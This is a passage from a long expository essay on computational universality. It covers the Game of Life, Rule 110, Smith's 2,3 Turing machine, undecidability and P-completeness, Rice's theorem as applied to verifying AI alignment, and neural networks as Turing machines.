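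The theorem does not prove that Life is Turing complete. A system that can simulate itself may be unable to simulate anything else. For example, a grid whose cells never change trivially simulates itself. The encoded state is also infinite, because even dead cells need working mega-cells, so an empty grid becomes an endless array of guns and gates. Myreen and Carneiro did not verify a finite pattern that acts as a universal Turing machine, such as Rendell's, and they left the connection to traditional models of computation for future work.

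Proof assistants can check proofs of universality. In *On Small Universal Reversible Turing Machines*, Yokoyama (2026) used the proof assistant Lean 4 to prove that several small reversible Turing machines are universal. A Turing machine is reversible if every configuration has at most one possible predecessor. An earlier book by Kenichi Morita left out the precise encodings and decodings for its machines because they would be lengthy, so Yokoyama had to supply them. The formal model also reproduced all but one of the step counts from the book's test runs.

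A reader of a machine-checked proof still has to trust the proof assistant and judge whether the definitions mean what they should. Yokoyama's definition, for example, requires the decoder to give the right answer regardless of how many blanks are written at the end of the final tape. A looser definition could have let this irrelevant detail change the answer. For Myreen and Carneiro's theorem, the definition of a Life step takes only a few lines, and anyone can compare it with Conway's rule.

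### When a cell makes a mistake

All these proofs assume that every cell follows the rule in every generation. Some errors would do no harm. A single cell that wrongly comes alive in empty space dies in the next generation, and a block that loses one cell grows it back. But suppose a glider loses the bottom-left of its five cells:

```
. O .      . . .      . . .
. . O      . . O      . O O
. O O      . O O      . O O
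```

After two generations, one wrong update has turned the glider into a block. The signal now reads as 0 when it should be 1, and the block stays in the path of the next glider.

A mega-cell takes about 3.5 × 10^11 cell updates to simulate one generation. At one random error per billion updates, each mega-cell would have about 350 errors per simulated generation, and the design includes nothing to repair a broken gun. *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (2024) describes automata such as Life as "generally vulnerable to noise".

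Other automata can withstand random errors indefinitely, provided the errors are rare enough. The simplest task is to remember one bit. All cells start as 0 or all start as 1, each update goes wrong with some small probability, and most cells should still hold the original value at any later time. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (Gács, 2023) explains why majority voting, in which each cell copies the majority of its neighbourhood, fails at this task on a line of cells. If the cells start as 0, errors will eventually produce a long run of 1s, and majority voting doesn't push the ends of the run in either direction. The ends move at random, and new runs appear before the old one has gone.

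The Russian mathematician Andrei Toom found rules that work in two dimensions. In the best-known one, each cell takes the majority value of itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. If a square island of 1s appears among 0s, its north-eastern corner has a 0 to the north and a 0 to the east, so it becomes 0. That exposes the two cells next to it, which change in the next step. Without further errors, the island disappears diagonal by diagonal, and a 10 × 10 square is gone after 19 steps. Under a majority vote of each cell and its four nearest neighbours, the same square would not shrink at all. Toom's result refuted the conjecture that a cellular automaton in which any update can go wrong must eventually lose all information about its starting state. The result applies only to an infinite grid, because random errors eventually erase the memory of any finite one.

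Remembering a bit is easier than computing. *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* (Gács, 2018) describes a three-dimensional automaton that uses Toom's method to simulate any one-dimensional automaton reliably. It could not be built to an arbitrary size in physical space, because correcting errors gives off heat and every cell would need its own route for the heat to escape.

The one-dimensional case is much harder, and Gács's construction for it takes more than 150 pages. Each block of cells acts as one cell of a second, more reliable automaton, whose cells form blocks that simulate a third, and so on. Damage at one level requires roughly two separate faults at the level below, so an error probability of ε becomes about ε² at the next level. An error probability of one in a thousand becomes one in a million, then one in a trillion. The blocks exist only as information in the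 cells' states, so errors damage them too, and the rule must constantly rebuild them.

Life is universal, so it can simulate Toom's and Gács's automata, but this does not give it their resistance to errors. Random faults would damage the gliders and guns that carry out the simulation, and Life's rule would not repair the damage.

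## How much of the computing may the encoding do?

If the encoder and decoder could do anything at all, every system would count as universal, even one that only slides its contents sideways. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, describe such a system, adapted from an example by Bruno Durand and Zsuzsanna Róka. Each cell in a line copies its right-hand neighbour, so the whole row moves one cell to the left at every step. The encoder runs a Turing machine and writes its successive configurations side by side. For the bit inverter on the input 101, the row would hold

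101 | 001 | 011 | 010

with the head and state marked in each block. The decoder reads the block at a fixed position, waits for the next block to arrive and reads that. The result always agrees with the Turing machine, and it would agree with a universal machine too. But the encoder has done all the computing, and if the machine never halts, the encoder never finishes writing.

The decoder can do the computing instead. In another of their examples, the automaton leaves the input unchanged and adds a 1 to a growing row of 1s at each step. After k steps, the decoder counts the 1s, runs the Turing machine for k steps on the stored input and reports the result.

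### The usual restrictions

The first restriction is that the encoder and decoder must be computable by a procedure that always finishes. Otherwise, the encoder could work out whether a program halts, which no Turing machine can do in general, and write the answer into a single cell.

The code must also be fixed in advance for all inputs. Someone who chose it after seeing each question could let a live cell mean "yes" for one and "no" for the next, and any system would then give correct answers.

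These two rules don't exclude the counting automaton, since its decoder is fixed and always finishes. A definition must therefore also limit how much computing the encoder and decoder do. Under Cotler and colleagues' definition, the encoder may write only a finite pattern, on a repeating background chosen from a finite list. Both the encoder and the decoder must finish within a time limit that is a computable function of the configuration's length. The sliding automaton doesn't meet this definition because its encoder writes an infinite history. The counting automaton doesn't meet it because a Turing machine can loop forever on ten squares of tape, and the decoder's work would then grow without limit while the configuration it returned stayed ten squares long.

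The same limits have to apply to whoever recognises the halting signal. A pushdown automaton is a machine whose only unlimited memory is one stack. One stack is too little for universality, but two can hold a Turing machine's tape, as in Rendell's machines. In an example from the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt's *Simplest universal Turing machine* (2007), one stack belongs to the system, a pushdown automaton, and the other to the judge that decides whether the system has halted. Together they can do everything a Turing machine can. To prevent this, Pratt limited the judge's resources by a computable function of the input's length.

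### Tag systems

Rule 110 is a harder case for these restrictions than Life because its starting states are much more elaborate. Matthew Cook's *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004) proves Rule 110 universal through two intermediate systems that work on strings of symbols.

A tag system deletes a fixed number of symbols from the front of its string at each step, often two, and adds a word at the end. The word depends only on the first of the deleted symbols. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, cites a small one by Liesbeth De Mol. With the letters changed, its rules are a → bc, b → a and c → aaa. Starting from three a's, it runs

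aaa → abc → cbc → caaa → aaaaa.

The system has turned three a's into five. In general, it halves an even number of a's and turns an odd number x into (3x + 1)/2, so the five a's become 8, then 4, 2 and 1. To simulate a Turing machine, a tag system stores the two halves of the tape as numbers, like the counters in Life, and writes each number as a run of repeated symbols.

A cyclic tag system is simpler still. Its string contains only Y and N, and it has a fixed list of words, called appendants, which it cycles through in order. At each step, it deletes the first symbol of the string. If that symbol was Y, it adds the current appendant to the end. It then moves on to the next appendant, whichever symbol it deleted.

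De Mol's system becomes a cyclic tag system if a, b and c are written as YNN, NYN and NNY. The list consists of the three translated right-hand sides followed by three empty appendants:

| Step | Current appendant | Symbol deleted | String afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | YNN YNN YNN |
| 1 | NYN NNY | Y | NN YNN YNN NYN NNY |
| 2 | YNN | N | N YNN YNN NYN NNY |
| 3 | YNN YNN YNN | N | YNN YNN NYN NNY |
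| 4 | empty | Y | NN YNN NYN NNY |
| 5 | empty | N | N YNN NYN NNY |
| 6 | empty | N | YNN NYN NNY |

The last string encodes abc, so six steps have reproduced one step of the tag system. The position of the Y in the first block determines which appendant is used, and the empty appendants let the second symbol disappear without effect.

### Gliders in Rule 110

Cook's construction carries out these steps with gliders on a background that repeats the 14 cells 00010011011111. Groups of stationary gliders in the middle encode the string, with its first symbol on the right. An endless series of gliders arrives from the right and encodes the list of appendants, repeated over and over. Each appendant begins with a cluster of gliders called a leader.

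When a leader hits the first symbol, the collision destroys the symbol and leaves one of two patterns behind. If the symbol was N, the pattern destroys the appendant's gliders as they arrive. If it was Y, the pattern converts them into moving data, which pass through the rest of the string without changing it. The next leader removes this pattern and goes on to the next symbol.

Moving data still have to stop at the far end of the string. A second stream, made up of gliders called ossifiers, comes from the left to stop them. When an ossifier meets a piece of moving data, the two turn into a stationary symbol.

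All of this depends on exact spacing. For example, the length of every appendant must be a multiple of six. A builder can ensure this by adding five Ns after each symbol and five empty appendants after each appendant, which would lengthen the three words in the table to 36, 18 and 54 symbols. The ossifiers must also be far enough apart that new data always reach the string before the next ossifier does.

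The halting signal uses that last danger. When the simulated Turing machine halts, the tag system stops adding symbols, and an ossifier eventually hits the string. The collision produces a glider that never appears otherwise. According to Cook, the sequence 01101001101000 appears in the row if and only if the machine halts, so an observer needs to look only for those 14 digits to detect halting.

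### Why the universality is weak

Both processions have to be infinite, because the cyclic tag system may go through its list any number of times. The starting state therefore needs a repeating pattern on each side, which makes the universality only weak. Esolang, a programming wiki, notes in *Rule 110* that nobody has shown the rule to be universal from a finite pattern on a row of zeros. For one cyclic tag system, each repeating block is more than 3,000 cells wide, according to Wolfram Science, the website for Wolfram's book.

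The background contributes something, since it allows smaller machines. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) presents one with two states and four symbols, whereas Minsky's well-known 1962 machine has seven states and four symbols.

Still, the background can't contain the answer to a particular problem. If the builder chooses one universal cyclic tag system, both repeating patterns stay the same for every program and input, and only the finite middle section changes. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) describes the patterns in the Rule 110 proof as constant words for this reason. Cotler and colleagues calculated that, with the faster construction by Neary and Woods, encoding and decoding both take polynomial time and an amount of memory proportional to the length of the simulated tape. Rule 110 therefore meets their definition of universality, which allows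 repeating backgrounds.

### The two-state, three-symbol machine

In 2007, Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether a Turing machine with two states and three symbols is universal. Alex Smith won it that October by proving that the machine is universal, but his proof needs a much more unusual starting tape than Cook's proof does.

Wolfram Science outlines the proof in two stages. Smith first showed, through a chain of intermediate systems, that the machine can run any cyclic tag system for any finite number of steps chosen in advance. A starting tape prepared for ten steps doesn't work for an eleventh, so he then joined the tapes for longer and longer runs end to end. The machine completes one run, moves on to the next stretch of tape and restarts the computation from the beginning, this time running it for more steps.

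The resulting tape is infinite and never settles into a repeating pattern. A fixed procedure produces it by repeatedly doubling the number of steps covered:

Init[2n] = Init[n] + F[Init[n], n, k].

Here the plus sign means joining two stretches of tape, and F builds the new stretch. The Thue–Morse sequence grows similarly. It starts with 0, and each doubling adds a copy with the digits switched, giving 01, 0110, 01101001 and so on. Each doubling is easy to compute, but the sequence never becomes periodic.

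Wolfram writes in *The Prize Is Won; The Simplest Universal Turing Machine Is Proved* that an early version of the proof in effect needed a separate universal computer to set up each program. Smith's revision removed that need. Pratt argued on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list that requiring the encoder to be non-universal was still too weak. His counterexample, in *Simple Turing machines, Universality, Encodings, etc* (2007), was a linear bounded automaton, a Turing machine that may use only an amount of tape proportional to the length of its input. It has finitely many configurations for each input, so it can't be universal.

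Pratt gave the details in a message that Smith (2007) quoted in his reply. Pratt's construction changes a universal machine so that it marks the end of its input and loops forever if its head reaches the mark, which makes it a linear bounded automaton. The changed machine is then run repeatedly on the same input, with one more square of tape each time. It halts on some length of tape if and only if the original machine halts on that input. The automaton is not universal, but together with an encoder that only adds tape, it can perform any computation. Pratt concluded that Smith's proof did not rule out that the two-state machine was merely an automaton of this kind.

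Smith replied that adding a finite amount of tape would not make the automaton universal, because the encoder would have to know in advance how much tape was enough. A search for a counterexample to a conjecture, for example, may need an amount of tape with no known limit. In his later message, he added that an endless series of longer tapes amounts to unlimited tape, which a linear bounded automaton by definition doesn't have. He therefore thought Pratt's example rested on contradictory assumptions.

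Pratt later accepted that Smith's machine makes a single run along one infinite tape, without anyone restarting it. In *2,3 Turing machine proof controversy* (2007), he called this less objectionable but still found it suspicious that the machine has to keep starting its computation over. A repeating background bothered him less, because a Turing machine with a few more states could produce one itself.

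Gifford (2007), in the same discussion, imagined a separate device that supplies pieces of tape as the machine needs them. The device would supply blanks for an ordinary Turing machine and copies of one fixed piece for a repeating background. For Smith's tape, it would have to do arithmetic on numbers that grow without limit throughout the computation. Gifford took this as strong evidence that the encoding does part of the computing.

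The prize did not settle which initial tapes should be allowed. Its rules left the definition of universality to the committee, and Martin Davis, a committee member quoted in Pratt (2007), *Smallest universal machine*, wrote that as far as he knew no member had ruled on whether the proof was valid. Wolfram (2007), in *Simple Turing Machines, Universality, Encodings, etc*, suggested that there might be a hierarchy of "levels of universality", based on how much computation it takes to prepare the input. Smith listed definitions of universality from strict to loose. Rule 110 met a definition one step stricter than the strictest one his own machine met, and he doubted that anyone could choose a cutoff that wasn't arbitrary.

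The cutoff can reasonably go between Cook's encoding and Smith's, however, because Cook's infinite patterns are the same for every input, while Smith's infinite tape contains work done for the particular computation. Cotler and colleagues' limits on backgrounds exclude Smith's tape if they are extended to Turing machines. His result is best stated conditionally, as showing that the machine is universal if the encoder may prepare an infinite, non-repeating tape by a simple procedure.

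### Does a rock compute?

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton. His argument relies on extreme freedom in choosing the encoding. A finite automaton has a finite number of states and a rule for moving between them, and the simplest kind takes no input.

Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, and a rock is in physical states r1, r2, r3 and r4 during four successive seconds. The rock's states all differ because its atoms move and its surroundings act on it. If A is defined as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the automaton would. With suitable definitions, the rock also implements any other automaton without input during the same four seconds.

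The philosopher David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that an implementation must also make the right transitions from states that did not occur. If the rock had started in some other state that counts as A, it would have had to move to a state that counts as B. Putnam's table covers only what happened during those four seconds, so it gives no reason to think the rock would have done so. The formula for simulation includes the same requirement, since it must hold for every configuration s, not only those in one run.

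Chalmers saw that this requirement was not enough by itself. An object with a dial that records the starting state and a clock that counts the steps can meet the requirement for any automaton without input, because the dial and clock readings determine which state the automaton should be in. The counting automaton above works in much the same way, with the stored input as the dial and the row of 1s as the clock.

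Chalmers therefore also required each component of a computation, such as each square of a tape, to correspond to a separate part of the object, and those parts to affect one another as the computation specifies. The counting automaton fails this test because the cells holding its input never change. A working computer passes it because each memory location has its own circuit and changes according to the program. On this view, a rock may still implement some very simple automata, but we have no reason to think it runs a word processor.

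### Simulating every cell

For cellular automata, intrinsic universality makes the matching of parts exact. An automaton is intrinsically universal if it can simulate every other automaton of the same dimension cell by cell. The encoder uses one finite table to replace each cell with a block of cells, and the simulating automaton takes the same number of steps for each step it simulates. Myreen and Carneiro's mega-cells work this way, although they simulate only Life. Durand and Róka showed that Life can simulate every two-dimensional automaton.

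This definition avoids several of the earlier disputes. The encoder works locally from a finite table, so it can't compute the future of the whole grid. Since the simulated automaton has no halting state, nobody has to choose a halting signal. An infinite starting state is also acceptable, because the simulated automaton is itself infinite and the encoder translates every part of it by the same rule.

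Intrinsic universality is a stronger property than the ability to simulate a Turing machine. Some reversible automata, in which every state of the grid has exactly one predecessor, can simulate a universal Turing machine, but Cotler and colleagues note that none can simulate an irreversible automaton cell by cell. Whether Rule 110 is intrinsically universal appears to be open. Cotler and colleagues prove that every intrinsically universal automaton supports self-replicating patterns, and they list whether Rule 110 does as unknown.

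A recent simulation of Rule 110 has the same block-by-block form. Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, reproduced it exactly with three rules that alternate along the line, so that every third cell follows the same one:

- Rule 36: the cell becomes 1 only if both neighbours differ from it.
- Rule 37: the same, except that a 0 between two 0s also becomes 1.
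- Rule 5: the cell becomes 1 only if both neighbours are 0.

Each of the three rules treats left and right alike, and on its own soon produces only frozen or oscillating patterns. Rule 110 is asymmetric, since a 0 becomes 1 if there is a 1 on its right, whatever is on its left. This asymmetry comes from the order of the three rules. Two rules in strict alternation could not produce it, because a, b, a, b has the same order in both directions.

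The encoder writes 0 as 100 and 1 as 000, and three steps of the mixture equal one step of Rule 110. These are the three steps for a block in three different surroundings:

| Left, centre, right in Rule 110 | Centre block at the start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 100 | 101 | 111 | 000 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
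| 1, 1, 1 | 000 | 011 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

This encoder is about as weak as an encoder can be, so the mixture is universal in the same sense as Rule 110, and it also requires infinite repeating patterns. Noronha also started the mixture from random cells. On rings of at least 256 blocks, between 91 and 100 per cent of runs ended up following Rule 110 everywhere. In the rest, regions followed it out of step with each other. Reaching this behaviour is much easier than computing with Rule 110, which still takes a carefully prepared starting state. Random errors also create regions that are out of step. Noronha roughly estimates that a row of 1,000 blocks avoids them only if fewer than about one cell in six million flips at each step.

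The mixture is a universal computer built from very simple rules, but part of its description is in how those rules are arranged. By Noronha's measure, specifying the mixture takes more information than specifying Rule 110 alone.

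## What follows once a system is proved universal?

A proof that a system is universal also shows that no general method can answer certain questions about its future. Such questions exist for Turing machines, and the encoder translates them into questions about any system that simulates Turing machines.

### The halting problem in Life

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose a program H always did this correctly. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text. D then does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs yes and halting if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, H's output about D is wrong either way, so no such H can exist.

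The same limit applies to Life. For any Turing machine M and input w, the encoder produces a finite pattern that simulates M on w. In Conway's design the computer destroys itself when it halts, leaving an empty grid, so the pattern dies out if and only if M halts on w. An algorithm that could tell whether each finite pattern ever dies out would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

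Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, consider the more general question of whether one finite pattern ever turns into another. They class it as Σ⁰₁-complete, meaning it is exactly as hard as the halting problem. Anyone can confirm a "yes" by running the first pattern until the second appears, but no method confirms every "no". If each pattern is instead a single block repeated in every direction, the question is decidable, because the repeating grid has finitely many possible states and must eventually return to an earlier one.

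The difficulty arises because the question sets no limit on the number of generations. Any fixed number of generations is computable, since a cell's state after t generations depends only on the square of 2t + 1 by 2t + 1 cells around it. For a hundred generations, that is 40,401 cells. *Life Without Death is P-complete* (Griffeath and Moore, 2018) estimates that direct simulation on a two-dimensional grid takes a number of steps proportional to t^3. The theorem rules out a single method that works for every pattern, but it may still be possible to prove what happens to any particular one.

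Undecidability can depend on the background too. Neary (2008), in *Small universal Turing machines*, reports that for Rule 110 on a line of zeros, it is decidable whether one pattern ever becomes another. This follows from the rule, because the leftmost 1 always creates a new 1 on its left, so the pattern's left end moves one cell left per step. Comparing the left ends of two patterns therefore gives the only step at which one could become the other. But on Cook's repeating backgrounds, no algorithm can always tell whether his halting sequence will appear.

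### Running Life backwards

Computing the next state in Life is easy, but finding a predecessor, a state that turns into a given one, can be very hard. Salo and Törmä (2023), in *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life*, used this problem to build logic circuits. Each wire is a two-cell-wide strip of live cells. If part of a wire's predecessor contains a certain striped pattern, the stripes must continue along the whole wire, repeating every three cells. The stripes can start in three positions, two of which stand for 0 and 1.

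Salo and Törmä then used SAT solvers, programs that search for values that make a logical formula true, to find patterns that force the stripes on neighbouring wires to obey logical rules. Finding a predecessor of the whole layout amounts to finding values that satisfy the circuit. Deciding whether a finite pattern on an empty grid has a predecessor is therefore NP-complete. The problem is decidable, but unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

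It is undecidable even whether a periodic grid has a predecessor. This is because the circuits can check whether the edges of coloured tiles match, and no algorithm can tell for every set of tiles whether copies of them can cover the plane. Salo and Törmä also found a grid, repeating every 6,210 cells in one direction and 37,800 in the other, that has predecessors but no periodic ones.

In 1972 Conway offered $50 for a configuration with a parent but no grandparent, and the forum user mtve found one in 2016. In a 2022 paper, Salo and Törmä proved that for every n, some configuration has an ancestor n generations back but none n + 1 generations back. They started from a repeating pattern whose only predecessor is itself. Changing one cell causes damage that spreads sideways by one column per generation in each direction. After n generations, they cut out a large patch around the damage. In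 any history of that patch, the intact surroundings force the damage to shrink with each step back, so none would be left n + 1 generations back. But the undamaged pattern only produces itself, so the patch has no ancestor that far back.

Life's limit set consists of the configurations that can still appear after any number of steps. Salo and Törmä showed that deciding whether a finite pattern occurs in this set is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. They also asked whether any two patterns that occur in the limit set can occur together in one of its configurations.

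Gan, Li and Zhu (2026), in *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared*, proved that two patterns that can each appear arbitrarily late in the Game of Life can't always appear together that late. Their first pattern has 3,959 specified cells, and the second is the same pattern turned by 90 degrees. If a configuration contains the first pattern, every ancestor an even number of generations back must contain it too, along with a vertical striped lane that gets longer the further back one goes. The second pattern forces a horizontal lane in the same way. If one configuration contained both patterns, however far apart, the lanes would cross in a sufficiently early ancestor and require different values for the same cell, so no such ancestor can exist. The proof depends on two local rules, which were established by computer checks. The result is a general fact about Life's late states rather than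 an undecidability result, and it could be proved even though Life is universal.

### How quickly can anyone predict Rule 110?

Undecidability does not affect how long it takes to predict a fixed number of steps. In Neary's thesis, the prediction problem for Rule 110 is to decide, given a starting row, a cell and a number t, whether that cell is 1 after t steps. In the input, t is written as a row of t marks, so a computer can simulate t steps in time polynomial in the input's length, which puts the problem in the class P.

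The class NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve together in polylogarithmic time, which is time bounded by a fixed power of the logarithm of the input length. A P-complete problem is one in P to which every other problem in P reduces efficiently. If any P-complete problem were in NC, then P would equal NC, which most researchers doubt but nobody has disproved.

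Cook's proof that Rule 110 is universal left open whether predicting it is P-complete. His simulation of Turing machines was exponentially slow, so a fast way to predict Rule 110 might still have been useless for predicting Turing machines. Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved P-completeness by giving a simulation with only a polynomial slowdown.

In the version in Neary's thesis, a cyclic tag system simulates the Turing machine directly. A cyclic tag system can read only the front of its string, so the symbol under the machine's head is hard to find. Neary puts that symbol at the end of the string and the machine's state at the front. Each pass through the string marks about half of the unmarked tape symbols, until only the scanned one is unmarked. A million symbols take about 20 passes. For a fixed Turing machine, simulating t steps takes on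 the order of t^2 log t steps of the cyclic tag system.

Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. Unless P = NC, no parallel computer with polynomially many processors can predict t steps in polylogarithmic time. Some other rules, such as Rule 90, can be predicted that quickly. Under Rule 90, each cell becomes 1 exactly when its two neighbours differ. After 1,024 steps, a cell is 1 exactly when the cells 1,024 places to its left and right differed at the start, and the same holds for every power of two. Any number of steps is a sum of powers of two, so a million steps take at most 20 such jumps.

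*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes too far when it argues that because Rule 110 is Turing complete, computing a cell in row N "requires simulating each step in sequence, without shortcuts". Universality alone doesn't imply this, since Cook's proof of universality left open whether Rule 110 is P-complete. P-completeness doesn't imply it either. A table with 4,096 entries can list every pattern of 12 neighbouring cells and the states of the middle four cells four steps later. A program with that table can compute every fourth row without computing the rows between, and HashLife does something similar at much larger scales. P-completeness rules out only enormous parallel speed-ups, and only if P ≠ NC.

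A cellular automaton can be hard to predict even without a glider gun or erasable memory. In Life Without Death, a dead cell with three live neighbours comes alive and stays alive forever. Griffeath and Moore built circuits from "ladders", straight structures that grow until another ladder blocks them. Ladder a gets past only if ladder b is not there to block it, which gives "a and not b", as with crossing gliders in Life. Predicting this rule for a limited time is P-complete too.

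### Hard cases and ordinary ones

Undecidability and P-completeness both concern the hardest cases, so a universal system can still be easy to predict in others. In the Game of Life, a lone block never changes, and a lone glider will have moved a trillion cells diagonally after four trillion generations. A universal machine is just as predictable when it runs a program that inverts each bit of its input.

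The theorems also do not show what happens from a random start. Salo and Törmä wrote that they "can say essentially nothing" about random configurations in Life. They could not even rule out that every finite pattern can be extended to a larger finite one that makes a chosen cell eventually stay dead, whatever surrounds it, although they strongly suspect this is false.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. Because the halting problem is undecidable, any general prediction method fails on some program and input, but this gives no reason to think that a particular model's ordinary behaviour is one of those cases.

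Wolfram made a much broader claim about ordinary behaviour. He conjectured that most systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find their nth step is to go through all the steps before it. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) objects that this definition isn't robust. For example, the table for Rule 110 skips three rows out of four, so Rule 110 fails the definition on a technicality. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) argues that a process should still count as irreducible if every route to step n goes through steps "not too different" from its own. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) makes this precise by requiring every method of computing step n to follow approximately the same path as computing steps 1 to n in turn.

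P-completeness can't serve as a definition of computational irreducibility. It describes how the amount of computation grows over infinitely many inputs. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) points out that Wolfram's idea is meant to apply even to a single run from one starting state. The paper also finds it unclear whether Wolfram means that no shortcut exists or only that nobody knows one.

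Another objection is that people rarely need to predict every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, replaced blocks of cells with single cells and looked for a rule that correctly predicted the simplified picture. They found such rules for automata in all four of Wolfram's classes, including those he thought irreducible. Some complex systems are therefore predictable at a coarser level of detail, although that level may not include what someone wants to know.

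Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence holds that almost all processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. This is a conjecture, and the proof that Rule 110 is universal gives it only limited support, because that proof depends on carefully prepared starting states. Complicated behaviour need not amount to universality, since logicians showed in the 1950s that some undecidable problems are strictly easier than the halting problem. However, their examples were artificial, and the word "almost" in the principle allows for exceptions.

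### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting result to nearly every question about what programs compute. Rice's theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, such as "it never outputs 5". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

The proof turns an algorithm that decides whether a program has P into a solution of the halting problem. In the first case, a program that never outputs anything lacks P, and some program G has it. For any machine M and input w, we can write a new program that takes an input y, runs M on w, ignores the result and then runs G on y. If M halts on w, the new program computes the same function as G and so has P. If M runs forever, the new program never outputs anything and so lacks P. Deciding whether the new program has P would therefore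 decide whether M halts on w. In the second case, a program that never outputs anything has P, and the same argument works with a G that lacks it.

The theorem covers only what a program computes. Whether a program's text is shorter than a thousand characters, for example, is easy to decide.

### Verifying AI programs

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what its developers intend. They assume a "judge", a computable function that approves or rejects each output given the input, and call a system aligned if the judge would approve its output on every input. Some programs meet this condition and others don't, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is aligned. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence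 Cannot be Contained*, earlier made a similar argument about whether an AI system would harm people. A program that runs a second program on a given input and then does something harmful is harmless exactly if the second program never halts, so deciding harm for every program would require solving the halting problem.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is about arbitrary programs. A developer can refuse to use any program that has not been proved safe, although this rules out some safe programs too. Melo and colleagues therefore propose building systems from parts with proven properties, joined in ways that preserve those properties.

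Melo and colleagues' simplest example is a neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers. It always halts, so a developer could in principle check its output on every possible input. This is infeasible in practice because an input of just 300 bits, or about 38 characters of text, has around 10^90 possible values. They suggest a filter instead, in which a judge examines each output as the system runs. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a default one that the judge is certain to approve. The combined system is provably aligned by the judge's standard, without anyone examining the network. But the default output may be useless, and the hard part is now writing a judge that captures what people want.

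Loops can undo the guarantee. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, an earlier version of the paper, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) note that a language model might never produce the token that ends its answer, so developers limit the number of tokens. An agent that calls the model repeatedly adds an outer loop, which may also run forever, and a judge of single answers does not assess the whole sequence. They propose a counter that forces the entire system into a final state after a set number of steps. They acknowledge that this makes alignment decidable but does not make the system aligned or the check practical to compute.

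*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) objects that halting doesn't solve the problem. It accepts that exhaustive search can decide whether any one fixed, finite system is safe, but argues that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. The argument uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is true in all finite structures. The theorem again rules out only a method that works for every statement. The output filter, for instance, has a short proof that applies to hardware of any size, provided the network and the judge always halt.

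Gumbau Mezquita's other argument concerns systems that rewrite themselves. Rice's theorem implies that, for some methods of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next change will preserve a safety property. Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that lasting safety can be certified only for a system that eventually stops changing what it computes.

A particular self-modifying program can still be proved safe. Suppose a program is safe if it always gives an answer and never outputs 5, and each modification adds 1 to every output. This example satisfies the conditions of Gumbau Mezquita's theorem, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next modification preserves safety. Yet a program that always outputs 6 will output 7 after one modification, then 8, and so on, so it is provably safe forever even though it never stops changing. A developer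 could also allow a system to make only changes that come with a proof of safety, though this would block some harmless changes.

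## How does a recurrent neural network simulate a Turing machine?

Unlike the layered network in Melo and colleagues' example, a recurrent network can keep updating its hidden state for any number of steps. To simulate a Turing machine, it must also be able to store an unlimited tape. If the number of neurons is fixed, it can store the tape only in the digits of the numbers those neurons hold.

### All-or-nothing neurons

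In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) described networks of simplified neurons that either fire or stay quiet at each time step. A neuron fires if enough of its excitatory inputs fired one step earlier and none of its inhibitory inputs did. A neuron with two excitatory inputs, a and b, computes "a or b" if one active input is enough to fire it, and "a and b" if it needs both. A neuron with an excitatory input a and an inhibitory input b computes "a and not b", as two crossing streams of gliders do in Life.

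If the connections form a loop, activity can circulate in it indefinitely, so the network can store information about something that happened at any time in the past. But N neurons that each either fire or stay quiet have only 2^N combined states, so the network is a finite automaton that reads its input symbol by symbol. A finite automaton can track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, which takes two states. It can't check, for strings of every length, whether a run of a's is followed by an equally long run of b's, because it would need a different state for each possible number of a's.

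McCulloch and Pitts noted that their networks can compute everything a Turing machine can if connected to a tape, but only some of it without one. Kleene (1951), in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, worked out which properties of an input the networks can detect without a tape. Computer scientists now call the corresponding sets of strings regular languages. Despite this limit, Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, thought a finite automaton was a better approximation to a physical machine than a Turing machine was.

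### A stack in one number

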